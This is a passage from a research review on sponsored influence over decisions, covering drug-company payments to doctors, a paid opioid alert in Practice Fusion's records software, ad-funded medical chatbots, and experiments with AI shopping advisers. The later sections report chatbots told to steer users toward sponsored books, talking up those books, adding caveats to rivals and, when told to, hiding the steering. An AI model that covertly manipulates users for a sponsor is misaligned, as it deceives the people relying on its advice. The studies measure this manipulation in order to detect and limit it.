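|---|---|---|---|
| DeJong and colleagues | Cross-sectional, one meal against none | Four brand-name drugs | Odds ratios of 1.18 to 2.18 |
| Inoue and colleagues | Matched on doctors' characteristics | Long-acting insulin | 57.8 more claims a year (75%) |
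| Inoue and colleagues | Also adjusted for all diabetes prescribing | Long-acting insulin | 3.9 more claims |
| Inoue and colleagues | Change from one year to the next | Long-acting insulin | 2.4 more claims (about 3%) |
| Carey and colleagues | Event study, first six months | All promoted Part D drugs | 2.2% more patients, 5.2% more spending |
| Carey and colleagues | Event study, one year | Cancer drugs given by doctors | 4.1% more spending |
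| Agha and Zeltzer | Fixed effects, small payments | Blood thinners | About 10% more prescribing |
| Shapiro | Sales visits, following year | Seroquel | About 14% more prescribing |
| Grennan and colleagues | Instrumental variable, 2018 draft | Two branded statins | 73% more prescribing |
| Grennan and colleagues | Instrumental variable, 2024 version | Two branded statins | 34% on average, 54% for doctors given meals |
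| Grennan and colleagues | Simulated ban on meals | Two branded statins | 19% fewer prescriptions |
| Eisenberg and colleagues | Hospitals with all four restrictions | Opioids | 8.8% less volume |

Better control for targeting doesn't move all the estimates in the same direction. The insulin estimates fall sharply as the adjustments improve, and those from the event studies are similarly low. The statin estimate is several times larger, although Grennan and colleagues controlled for targeting as carefully as anyone.

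Most of that gap probably arises because the two studies measure different things. Carey and colleagues measure what happens in the year after a company starts paying a doctor who had gone at least a year without a recorded payment for that drug. Grennan and colleagues compare doctors who have a relationship with the company with doctors who have none. Some of those relationships could have been a decade old by 2011, when Lipitor had been on the market for 15 years. Meals also tended to recur, with 73% of doctors who got one from a company getting another the year after. A long relationship might affect prescribing much more than a few lunches would.

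If the operator of an AI adviser stops showing sponsored products to a random group of users for two weeks, it will learn what two weeks of nudges add to whatever those users already believe about the brands. If the adviser has recommended one make of running shoe for a year, those users will keep buying it for a while, so the measured effect will be small. To measure the whole year's effect, the operator would have to withhold the nudges from some users from the start.

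The gap widens if companies target responsive doctors. An event study estimates the effect on doctors who received payments, so its estimate should be compared with the 54% for cardiologists who got meals, rather than the 34% for the average cardiologist. One possible objection is that doctors whose first recorded payment came as late as August 2014 were less responsive than the regulars, because companies had not thought them worth visiting before. That may be true of the cancer doctors, but for Part D drugs Carey and colleagues got very similar results when they included the earlier recipients again.

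Differences between drugs explain part of the spread. Doctors have more to learn about a new blood thinner than about an old statin, and a representative with new information should have more effect. But this can't easily account for the gap between 5% and 54%, since Carey and colleagues analyzed statins and two other classes separately and report that their main findings held, though less precisely. Grennan and colleagues pointed out that cardiologists had little left to learn about Lipitor or Crestor by 2011, yet both of the team's estimates are far larger than the 2% to 5% from the event studies. If either estimate is right, the meals worked mainly by reminding or persuading doctors.

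The percentages also measure different outcomes. Spending, the number of patients and a drug's share of prescriptions need not rise by the same percentage. For Part D drugs, the percentage increase in spending was more than twice the increase in the number of patients.

The remaining problem is bias, which probably runs in opposite directions for the two best designs. Event studies will underestimate the effect if unpaid doctors pick up habits from paid colleagues or meet sales representatives without accepting a meal, and both happen. The instrumental-variable estimate will be too high if doctors in regions with strict hospitals were already more sceptical of branded drugs, which is plausible where the leading hospital has banned sales representatives. The event studies are the better guide to the effect of a few more lunches, and an increase of 2% to 5% is a reasonable reading. The evidence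 supports a larger effect from ending the practice altogether, but how much larger is uncertain because the estimate was revised from 73% to 34% and has a wide margin of error.

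## Gifts, samples and sales visits in controlled trials, and doctors' own accounts

Drug companies choose which doctors to visit, so every estimate from payment data depends on some assumption about how they choose. A randomised trial wouldn't need that assumption because it would assign company-paid lunches to doctors by chance, but nobody seems to have published such a trial. In *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues (2017) searched for studies of practising doctors up to July 2016. They would have included experiments, but all 19 studies they found were observational. Pooling six of them gave an odds ratio of 2.52, which has the same targeting problem as the underlying studies.

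Researchers have instead randomised parts of the sales visit, such as the free sample, the conversation and the small gift.

### Samples without the sales visit

Representatives often leave free samples for doctors to give to patients. Adair and Holmgren (2005), in *Do drug samples influence resident prescribing behavior?*, studied 29 residents (doctors in training) at an inner-city clinic. A randomly selected half agreed not to use the samples there. Over six months, Adair and Holmgren observed 390 decisions to start a patient on a drug when the residents could choose between a heavily advertised drug and a cheaper, generic or over-the-counter alternative.

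Residents with access to samples chose an unadvertised drug in 131 of 202 decisions (65%), compared with 138 of 188 (73%) for those without. Residents with samples also chose over-the-counter drugs less often (25% of decisions versus 39%). The first difference, 8.6 percentage points, implies a persuasion rate of about 12% in favour of the advertised drugs.

This is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the difference between the groups as randomly assigned. It includes every decision by a resident with access to samples, even when the resident never opened the sample cupboard, so the effect of using a sample was presumably larger. Both groups worked in the same clinic and probably met the same representatives, so the comparison separates the effect of samples from the effect of sales visits. Payment data can't separate the two because Open Payments leaves out samples.

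The trial was very small, though. All 390 decisions came from 29 residents, so two or three with strong habits could have produced much of the gap. The residents also knew which group they were in, and promising to avoid samples may have made some of them think harder about advertised drugs in general.

### Visits from people with nothing to sell

In academic detailing, a trained visitor comes to the doctor's workplace, as a sales representative would, but discusses evidence instead of promoting a product. The topic might be when to prescribe antibiotics. *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (2007), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 69 randomised trials of such visits, involving more than 15,000 health professionals. It put the median effect at 5.6 percentage points more compliance with the recommended practice, with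 the middle half of results between 3.0 and 9.0 points. For prescribing alone, the median was 4.8 points, with the middle half between 3.0 and 6.5.

More recent studies give a similar median but vary more. Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, reviewed 118 studies, some of them not randomised. In the 36 with the least risk of bias, the share of patients using the targeted drugs changed by a median of 4.0 percentage points in the intended direction. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.3 to 11.3 points, so in a quarter of them the visits achieved almost nothing.

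An effect of 4 or 5 percentage points is much larger than one would expect from the event studies of payments. Carey and colleagues found 2.2% more patients, but that is a relative increase. If a fifth of a doctor's eligible patients were already on the drug, the increase would be less than half a percentage point, about a tenth of the effect of the academic visits.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the trials work. Their organisers look for practices that need improving, which leaves plenty of room for change. More than half of the studies that Rome and colleagues reviewed also combined the visits with other measures, such as feedback or computer reminders. A doctor in the payment data may also have heard the pitch before, on unrecorded visits without food.

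Doctors may also pay more attention to a visitor who has nothing to sell. These trials can't show whether they do, because no company representative delivered the same message for comparison. If so, a sponsor could gain more from an AI adviser that users believe is neutral than from an openly commercial one. The trials do show that conversation can change prescribing without a gift.

### Gifts without a conversation

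Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a gift. In *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012), students in Munich played producers, clients and decision-makers. The decision-maker had to buy one of two products for a client and received a fixed wage of 20 tokens to choose in the client's interest. Each product was a lottery. In one round, the first paid the client 5 or 15 points and the second paid 13 or 19, with equal chances.

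Before each choice, one producer could keep a token or pass it to the decision-maker, who would then receive two. The producer had to decide before learning what either product was worth, so the decision-maker could not infer anything about quality from the gift. Producers never found out which product the decision-maker chose, and everyone got new, anonymous partners after each round, so decision-makers could not earn a second gift by returning the favour.

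Decision-makers chose the potential giver's product 34% of the time when gifts were impossible, 68% after receiving a gift, and 21% when the producer could have given a gift but didn't. The effect of a gift should be measured against the version where gifts were impossible. Comparing people who got a gift with people who were denied one would exaggerate the effect, because some decision-makers punished producers for withholding it.

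The final paper, published in 2017, had twice as many observations for this comparison. Malmendier and Schmidt estimated the effect of a gift at 29 points, somewhat less than before, and the effect of withholding it at minus 15, slightly more than before. They also ran a version of the experiment with no client, in which decision-makers bought the product for themselves. The table shows the change in how often decision-makers chose the giver's product after a gift, compared with the version without gifts.

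| Giver's product, compared with its rival | Choosing for a client | Choosing for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points better on average | +5 pp | +12 pp |
| Equal on average | +39 pp | +33 pp |
| 2 points worse | +37 pp | +20 pp |
| 6 points worse | +27 pp | −6 pp |
| All rounds | +29 pp | +19 pp |

Several of the smaller figures could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two overall averages. The contrast is much clearer for products that were 6 points worse. People accepted these plainly inferior products when choosing for someone else but not when choosing for themselves. Even when choosing for a client, decision-makers seldom chose a giver's product that was 16 points worse.

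The shoe buyer in the earlier example chooses for herself, so she should be harder to influence than a doctor choosing for a patient. But the students could see what each product was worth, and she may have to rely on the adviser to tell her. Gratitude towards a sponsor might not lead people to choose a visibly bad product, but a misleading description could keep them from seeing that it is bad.

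Malmendier and Schmidt also told some clients about the gift and the choice. The gift still raised the choice of the giver's product by 22 points, not significantly less than when clients weren't told. Tripling the gift's size appeared to weaken the effect to 16 points, though that difference was only marginally significant. Carey and colleagues likewise found that cheap meals influenced prescribing about as much as larger payments did.

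A field experiment gives some idea of whether this happens outside the laboratory. Maréchal and Thöni (2018), in *Hidden Persuaders*, worked with five sales representatives who visited 220 Swiss drug stores and pharmacies to sell products such as shower gel. In a random half of the meetings, the representative began by handing over six tubes of toothpaste, worth less than $10 in total. Average revenue in these meetings was more than double that in the others. After adjustment for differences between the shops, the gift added 58 Swiss francs per meeting, but the margin of error runs from about 8 to 109 francs.

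The buyers placed their orders during the meeting, before they could try the toothpaste. The gift might simply have made them listen longer, so Maréchal and Thöni counted how many of five special offers each representative presented. The average was 4.2 with the gift and 3.8 without, and adjusting for this barely changed the estimated effect of the gift.

The gain seemed to come from shop managers and from buyers who already knew the representative. At first meetings, average revenue was 11 francs with the gift and 24 without it. Maréchal and Thöni hadn't planned these comparisons, and none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of possible subgroups. The representatives also knew when they were giving a gift and may have sold with more confidence. The trial is reasonable evidence that small gifts can increase sales in business, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate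 of how much.

### Would the same influence work through an AI adviser?

An actual sales visit combines several kinds of influence, and they lead to different predictions about a person using an AI adviser.

If doctors are swayed mainly by reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, then an AI adviser's steering should have little effect on users, because the sponsor hasn't given them anything. Users may be grateful for a free service, but that can't lead them to favour a brand they don't connect with the service. Any reciprocity would be easier to find in a promotion with an obvious giver, such as a discount from a named seller.

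Information should matter more when the user knows little about the products. A sales representative selects facts for the doctor, and an adviser can do the same for a shopper. If so, someone buying her first pair of running shoes would be easier to steer than someone buying her tenth, and independent reviews would reduce the effect. The academic detailing trials are the most relevant medical evidence, although their visitors were trying to improve doctors' decisions.

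Drawing a user's attention to a product could influence their choice even if they learned nothing new. A sales representative depends on the doctor remembering the drug when the right patient comes in, perhaps a week later, while an AI adviser can name the product as the user is choosing. If the effect comes from attention, putting a familiar shoe at the top of the list should increase its sales immediately, and placing a second sponsored shoe beside it should reduce that gain.

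Influence through familiarity would take longer to build. A drug name that a doctor has heard at 20 lunches may feel safer to her than one she has heard once, whatever the representative said about it. If so, an experiment with a single shopping session would miss most of the effect on a user who sees the same brand recommended for months.

Free samples also make one choice easier than the others, because the patient can start treatment without paying. A button that buys the sponsored shoe in one step could have a similar effect, even if the adviser's text were neutral.

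These mechanisms can operate together, and the medical trials don't show how much each contributes to the effect of an ordinary sales visit. But only reciprocity clearly needs a gift, so the lack of one is not a good reason to expect AI advisers to have no influence.

### Asking doctors whether it works

Asking people whether a gift or a recommendation had influenced them would be much cheaper. Steinman and colleagues asked 105 internal medicine residents in 1999. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach, 2017) reports that 61% believed gifts and contact with representatives did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors. A later survey of 1,038 German medical students found a smaller gap in the same direction. About 25% thought gifts would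 influence their own future prescribing, and 45% thought they would influence their classmates'.

These answers are hard to reconcile, but they don't show whether people underestimate their own susceptibility or overestimate everyone else's. In the Munich experiment, people overestimated everyone else's. Malmendier and Schmidt paid decision-makers for accurate estimates of how often they had chosen the product their client preferred. Their average estimate was 64.0%, and the true figure was 63.9%. They guessed that other decision-makers had chosen the client's preferred product only 57.9% of the time.

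The students had a much easier task than a doctor does. They had just made 20 choices between products with known values, they could see when a gift arrived, and they earned more for an honest answer. A doctor has to judge her own prescribing over months or years in which she also read journals, talked to colleagues and saw different patients. Admitting that she was influenced could also mean admitting that she had let a patient down.

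In the late 1980s, drug companies invited doctors from a large American medical centre, each with a companion, on all-expenses-paid trips to resorts for symposia on two new hospital drugs. Ten doctors attended each symposium. Orlowski and colleagues examined the hospital pharmacy's records for about 22 months before the trips and 17 months after. Use of the drugs roughly tripled, although the doctors had said that such a trip would not affect their prescribing.

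The trips may not have caused all of the threefold rise. Both drugs were new, so their use might have grown anyway, and the companies chose whom to invite. Orlowski and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by comparing the hospital with other large hospitals that used the drugs, but a study of one hospital and 20 travellers is too small to show how much of the increase the trips caused. The doctors were still wrong to be confident that nothing would change, because the pharmacy's records later showed the increase.

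Greater exposure doesn't seem to make people more aware of the influence either. In a Canadian survey of 105 psychiatry residents that Fickweiler and colleagues reviewed, those who had received more money and promotional items were more likely to believe that talking to representatives did not affect their prescribing. Perhaps they were justifying what they had accepted, or perhaps people who feel immune accept more. A researcher who relied on their answers could conclude that the doctors who received the most were the least influenced.

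Doctors could honestly report no effect even if payments increased prescribing. Carey and colleagues' event study implies about one extra Medicare patient on the drug for every seven doctors paid. If one doctor accounted for that patient, the other six would be right to say that the lunch had changed nothing, and the seventh might remember only that the drug had seemed suitable.

Shoppers can make the opposite error, as when someone who was always going to buy the sponsored shoe sincerely thanks the adviser for finding it. She can describe how the purchase felt, but she can't check what she would have bought after a neutral reply. Questions are better suited to measuring detection, meaning whether users noticed that the adviser was steering them and can say towards what. Shoppers often fail to notice the steering.

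## Paid prompts inside medical software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made electronic health record software, which doctors use to read patients' histories, write notes and order drugs. It gave the software to doctors for free and earned money from drug companies. From July 2016 to spring 2019, the software also showed doctors prompts about pain treatment that an opioid maker had paid for and helped design. The doctors didn't know this, so no survey of them could have detected the opioid maker's influence.

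In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture over the opioid prompts. The rest settled civil claims, which also covered thirteen other sponsored prompts and false statements about what the software could do. The total is therefore a poor measure of the harm the opioid prompts did.

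The case combines both readings of the comparison with doctors. A sponsor paid the maker of an advice system (the reward reading), and the system then prompted the doctor (the persuasion reading). The prompts followed fixed rules, though, and could not adapt their wording to each user as an AI adviser can.

### How the alert worked

The court papers call the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". A later commentary, *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, identifies the company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue wanted to sell more extended-release opioids, which act over many hours and are highly addictive.

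The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes three alerts. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain's severity and its effect on the patient if the patient had scored four or more twice within three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third told the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of ten options in alphabetical order, with "Opioid Therapy" seventh and extended-release drugs mentioned in brackets.

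The menu presented drugs like Purdue's leading opioid as equal alternatives to exercise advice, physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients with milder pain who had never taken an opioid. The label of Purdue's drug reserved it for severe, round-the-clock pain that other treatments could not control. Staff at both companies had read new federal guidelines that advised doctors to start with short-acting opioids, if they used opioids at all, but left that advice out.

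The alert named no brand, but Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so Purdue stood to gain from almost any growth in that market. A check for paid influence that only searches an AI adviser's replies for the sponsor's name would miss a nudge like this.

In April 2014, a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that sponsored influence on clinical decisions had "legal implications", unlike a marketing banner that might influence prescribing. The company later sold sponsors influence on clinical decisions.

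### What the sponsor paid and expected

Purdue paid $959,700, of which $815,100 was for the alert and the rest for an analysis of past records. The money came in equal parts from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands.

Before the sale, Practice Fusion calculated that Purdue would earn between 5.8 and 7.8 times what it paid. One version of the model predicted 2,777 extra patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. The employee who built the model was the only one to receive a commission on the deal. He told colleagues to leave the return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person.

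Purdue's marketers were more cautious. The US Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the document that set out the charges, reports that they first expected two dollars back for every dollar spent, and later $1.31. But they also expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids, about eight times Practice Fusion's figure. The two companies must have been counting different things or assuming very different values for a patient. All of these figures are forecasts, so they show what the sponsor was willing to believe when it signed but don't measure the alert's effect.

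### Did prescribing change?

In December 2016 Practice Fusion presented early results at Purdue's headquarters. The alert had fired during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. The company reported a "general shift" from short-acting to extended-release opioids since the launch. This comparison over time can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those months.

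Purdue's internal emails mention a test group and a control group, although the court papers don't explain how the groups were formed. A poster the companies later presented at a symposium reported that providers with the alert completed 4,800 to 6,300 more care plans a month than those without it. It also reported that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy fell from 33.1% to 20.2%.

The share of plans that include opioids can fall while the number of such plans rises. If doctors had written 1,000 plans at the start and 2,000 at the end, the number with opioids would have risen from 331 to 404. The poster did not report actual prescriptions, which Purdue had paid to change.

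Prosecutors also said that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of extended-release prescriptions after an alert, but that count does not show how many the alerts caused. The US Department of Justice put the number of additional prescriptions in the tens of thousands, because providers who received the alerts prescribed these drugs at a higher rate than those who did not. Practice Fusion admitted the higher rate, but the facts it accepted do not include a number of extra prescriptions.

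This second figure has a comparison group, but the targeting problem could still affect it. Two of the three alerts fired only for patients with pain, so a doctor with many such patients would both see more alerts and prescribe more opioids. The charges describe no adjustment for this. Even at face value, the effect per alert was very small. The alerts fired more than 230 million times, so tens of thousands of extra prescriptions would mean one for every 2,000 to 12,000 alerts.

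### An independent estimate

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, made a much better comparison. A federal programme had paid doctors to adopt electronic records and published which product each one used. Li and Zhou identified 5,401 doctors who had chosen Practice Fusion years before the company designed the opioid alert, and compared them with about 52,000 doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. They looked up how many Medicare claims each doctor generated for long-acting opioids, the category that includes Purdue's drugs.

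| Average long-acting opioid claims per doctor per year | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Users of other software | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as regulators and the public turned against opioids. While the alert was running, claims fell by 15% among Practice Fusion's users and 21% among the other doctors, so the users' figures alone might have made the alert look harmless. After adjusting for differences in patients and for local trends, Li and Zhou estimated that the alert raised claims by 5.9%, or about 0.8 per doctor per year. The number of patients receiving the drugs rose by 2.8%, close to the 2.2% that Carey and colleagues found after a first payment from a drug company.

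At 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year, the 5,401 doctors would account for about 13,000 extra Medicare claims over three years. These doctors were a small fraction of the 97,000 providers who saw the alert, and many of their patients had other insurance. The prosecutors' estimate of tens of thousands therefore looks plausible, even though their method was weak.

Some checks support the comparison. Claims for short-acting opioids, which the alert was not meant to increase, did not differ significantly between the groups, and claims for antibiotics and antipsychotics did not rise. Hardly any doctors changed software, so those who liked opioids can't have moved to Practice Fusion for the alert. The estimate includes doctors who ignored the alert, as an intention-to-treat estimate would.

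The main weakness is that there are only three years of data from before the alert to check whether the groups were moving in parallel. The result is still significant at the usual 5% level if any unrelated drift between the groups after 2016 was up to three-quarters as large as the biggest drift before then, but not if it was just as large. The direction of the effect therefore seems well supported, but its exact size is uncertain.

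The gap did not close after Practice Fusion removed the alert in spring 2019. From 2019 to 2021, its users generated 11.6% more claims than expected from the other doctors' trend. The gap was about as large among doctors who had moved to a new workplace and so had mostly new patients, which suggests that it was not mainly caused by dependent patients who kept asking for the drug. Li and Zhou conclude that the alert had changed the doctors' habits. If they are right, a two-week holdout would miss this kind of lasting influence.

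They also found a much larger effect, about 18%, among doctors who had no long-acting opioid claims in 2015, and almost none among those with about three. That fits the idea that people are easier to influence when they know less about a product. But the estimate is negative for doctors with more than about three claims, and it is hard to see why the alert would have made them prescribe less. Also, doctors with no claims one year can only stay at zero or increase the next, with or without an alert. The regression, as reported, has no matching term for doctors who used other software, so some of this difference may not be due to the alert.

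### Assistants funded by advertising

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that uses the medical literature to answer clinicians' questions. Like Practice Fusion's software, it is free to doctors and earns money from advertising. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that two-thirds of American doctors use it and that investors recently valued the company at $15 billion.

*OpenEvidence* (2026), on the site iamedicale, summarises a study in the medical journal JAMA of how American clinicians use the tool. More than 950,000 of them asked OpenEvidence 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and over 703,000 were active each month by the end. A third of the questions were about treatment. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions concerned matters outside the clinician's own field, where a slanted answer would be hardest to spot. The study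 did not measure whether the answers were accurate or what happened to patients, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any American hospital could build its tool into the hospital's records system for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). This puts the tool on the screen where doctors prescribe, which is also where Practice Fusion's alert appeared.

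Selling advertisements to drug companies is legal, but Practice Fusion sold influence over the clinical advice itself, which was an offence. A study of prescribing therefore needs to establish whether an advertisement can affect the software's answer or only the doctor who sees it. Advertisements can sway general-purpose models that receive them. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test in which a labelled drug advertisement raised the share of replies choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. The test involved no doctors, and according to iamedicale's account of it, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), nobody knows whether such replies change prescriptions. A platform can prevent advertisements from affecting its model's answers by keeping them away from the model, but doctors may still prescribe differently after seeing them.

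Li and Zhou's method would be hard to repeat for OpenEvidence. Its users chose it recently and for their own reasons, and younger doctors use it most. Two-thirds of doctors already use it, so those who don't are probably unusual. The tool may also change prescribing through its ordinary answers, so comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of the advertisements with that of the advice.

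A better study would compare users with one another, using the platform's advertising logs. These should show which doctor saw which advertisement and when, and insurance claims show which prescriptions that doctor's patients filled. The Open Payments database would not help, because an advertisement transfers nothing of value to the doctor.

Suppose 10,000 doctors ask about preventing blood clots in the month before a campaign for one blood thinner begins, and another 10,000 ask in the month after. If 20% of the first group and 21% of the second prescribe the drug within 30 days, the campaign may have added one percentage point. Both groups had a reason to ask, which removes much of the targeting problem. The researcher would still need to check whether prescribing of the drug also rose among doctors the campaign didn't reach, because a new trial published that month could also explain the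 increase. The yearly totals in the public Medicare files that Li and Zhou used would be too coarse for this comparison, but researchers can get dated claims.

### How far the Practice Fusion case carries

The evidence about Practice Fusion is unusually detailed because prosecutors obtained the company's emails. According to its agreement with the US Department of Justice, Practice Fusion did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors formally demanded documents about Purdue. The settlement required it to publish records of its unlawful conduct. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* drew on an archive of more than three million opioid-industry documents to study another prescribing tool.

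It is much harder to say how common such deals are. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* counted six companies that had settled with the government, and only one of those cases concerned influence on opioid prescribing. Such schemes may be rare, or investigators may seldom find them.

The 5.9% also doesn't apply to paid influence in general, because it comes from one alert for an addictive class of drugs, at a time when most doctors were cutting back on prescribing them. A chatbot's recommendation of a blood thinner or a running shoe could have a much larger effect or none. Studying Practice Fusion's thirteen other sponsored alerts would be a good way to find out how much the effect varies, because they ran in the same software with different drugs and wording.

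## Experiments in which people shop with an AI adviser

Researchers who study AI advisers can build the adviser themselves, randomly choose which products it favours, and give some participants a version that favours none. Several teams have done this since 2024. Their experiments avoid most of the targeting problem in studies of doctors, where researchers have to work with whatever the drug companies chose to do. But most of the experiments take place in an invented shop.

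### A bookshop with randomly chosen sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most informative of these experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. After the experiment, the team found that it couldn't deliver the eBooks and paid participants the books' price instead.

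The software marked a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, and promoted them in one of five ways:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page with ten results, where the two sponsored books came first, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions of all five.
- **Chat persuasion:** the same chatbot, with an instruction to persuade the user to pick a sponsored book.
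- **Persuasion with labels:** the persuading chatbot, plus a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- **Subtle persuasion:** the persuading chatbot, with a further instruction to hide what it was doing.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, chosen at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. The models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

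| Version | Picked a sponsored book | Persuasion rate, compared with search | Kept the book over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | – | 33.1% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 6% | 30.3% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 50% | 37.6% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 43% | 38.7% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 24% | 38.2% |

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were on average as appealing as the others. People who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so a rate well above 20% must come from how the shop presented the books. None of the studies of drug-company payments had a baseline like this.

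Search placement did only slightly better than chance, and the difference could easily be luck. Chat placement beat chance, but it did not beat search placement by a statistically significant margin. The effect was much larger when the researchers told the model to persuade. For chat persuasion compared with search, the persuasion rate is (0.612 − 0.224) / (1 − 0.224) = 0.50, which means the chatbot persuaded about half of the people who would not have chosen a promoted product using search.

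Salvi and colleagues describe 61.2% as nearly triple the rate for traditional search placement. But their search page was a weak form of advertising because it only moved the sponsored books up the page. Chat placement is a better baseline for measuring steering, because both groups used the same chatbot and only the instruction differed. Against that baseline, the effect is 34.4 percentage points and the persuasion rate is 47%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

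### What a changed pick was worth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet only about a third of participants kept theirs. In pilot tests that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash.

The share of people who kept their book did not differ significantly between the five versions, although Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the chatbots would increase it. The persuading chatbots clearly diverted people from one book to another, but there was no clear sign of expansion.

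The team argues that people who had been talked into books they didn't want would have taken the dollar instead of keeping them. As a rough check, suppose the chatbot changed the picks of 38.8% of its users, only 20% of those people kept their book, and everyone else kept theirs at the search group's rate of 33.1%. Overall, 28% of the chatbot's users would then have kept their book, 5 points fewer than in the search group. The experiment's margin of error just rules out a fall that large, so the people who switched can't have liked their books much less than other people liked theirs.

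However, the equal rates may show that people were indifferent rather than convinced of their choice. Someone who finds five novels about equally appealing loses little by taking the one the chatbot recommends, and will keep it as readily as any other.

This affects how much the 38.8-point shift is worth to a seller. If about a third of people prefer their book to a dollar, and that share is the same for sponsored and other books, the shift is roughly 13 points when counting only choices of books that people prefer to a dollar. Using each group's own rate gives about 16 points, but the difference between those rates may be due to chance. Thirteen points is still well over twice the median effect on prescribing in the academic detailing trials. But nobody in the experiment had to pay $7.40 for a book, and the pilot suggests that very few would have.

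The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and let everyone choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, 3.2 with chat placement and a negligible 1.2 with search. In the main persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and five switched from the dollar to the book.

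Regret about the book does not explain the whole fall. Chat placement had affected few picks, yet people in that group still changed their minds about their books after the debriefing. Those who had seen labels all along changed their minds as often as those who had seen none. Some participants probably disliked learning that they had been in a study of manipulation, and the dollar gave them an easy way to show it.

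### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues used three newer models to classify what the chatbots wrote about each book, and checked the results against human judgments. When told to persuade, the chatbots almost always praised the sponsored book in glowing terms and hardly ever praised the others that way. They were 65 points more likely to link a book to the user's tastes if it was sponsored. Claims about a book's acclaim that could not be confirmed from the catalogue were 43 points more common for sponsored books, but plainly false claims were rare.

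The chatbots also made the unsponsored books less attractive. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common for these books than for sponsored ones, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 percentage points more common. On average, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

These put-downs predicted a sponsored pick better than the praise did. Conversations in which the model attached caveats only to the unsponsored books ended in a sponsored pick about 21 points more often than conversations without that imbalance. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 12 points for links to the user's tastes. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign the tactics. A user who was already leaning toward the sponsored book may have prompted more one-sided replies.

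When told to be subtle, the chatbots still wrote more about the sponsored books, but the gap shrank from 67 words to 29. The gap in perfunctory descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the gap in appeals to personal taste fell from 65 points to 33. The sponsored-choice rate fell to 40.7%, so concealment removed about half of the effect compared with search. A company that wanted to steer its users would have to choose between influencing more of them and keeping the influence hidden.

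### Two smaller shopping experiments

Two years earlier, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to demonstrate that a chatbot could steer shoppers. In the experiment, 528 people in Britain chatted for up to ten minutes with an assistant based on GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then said which they would want to buy. The researchers told the assistant to favour the first book for a random half of the participants and the second for the other half. They also told it not to lie.

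Reversing the direction of the steering changed the share choosing a given book by 36 percentage points. This isn't directly comparable with the 38.8 points in the later bookshop experiment, because Werner and colleagues compared pushes in opposite directions, with no neutral assistant as a baseline. If both pushes were equally strong, each shifted the share by about 18 points from neutral. Starting from an even split, that would be a persuasion rate of 36%, somewhat below the later result.

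The choice was also hypothetical. The researchers picked two books by the same author, in the same genre and at similar prices, so that few people would arrive with a strong preference. These conditions make it easier to show that steering is possible, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to how large it would be in a shop.

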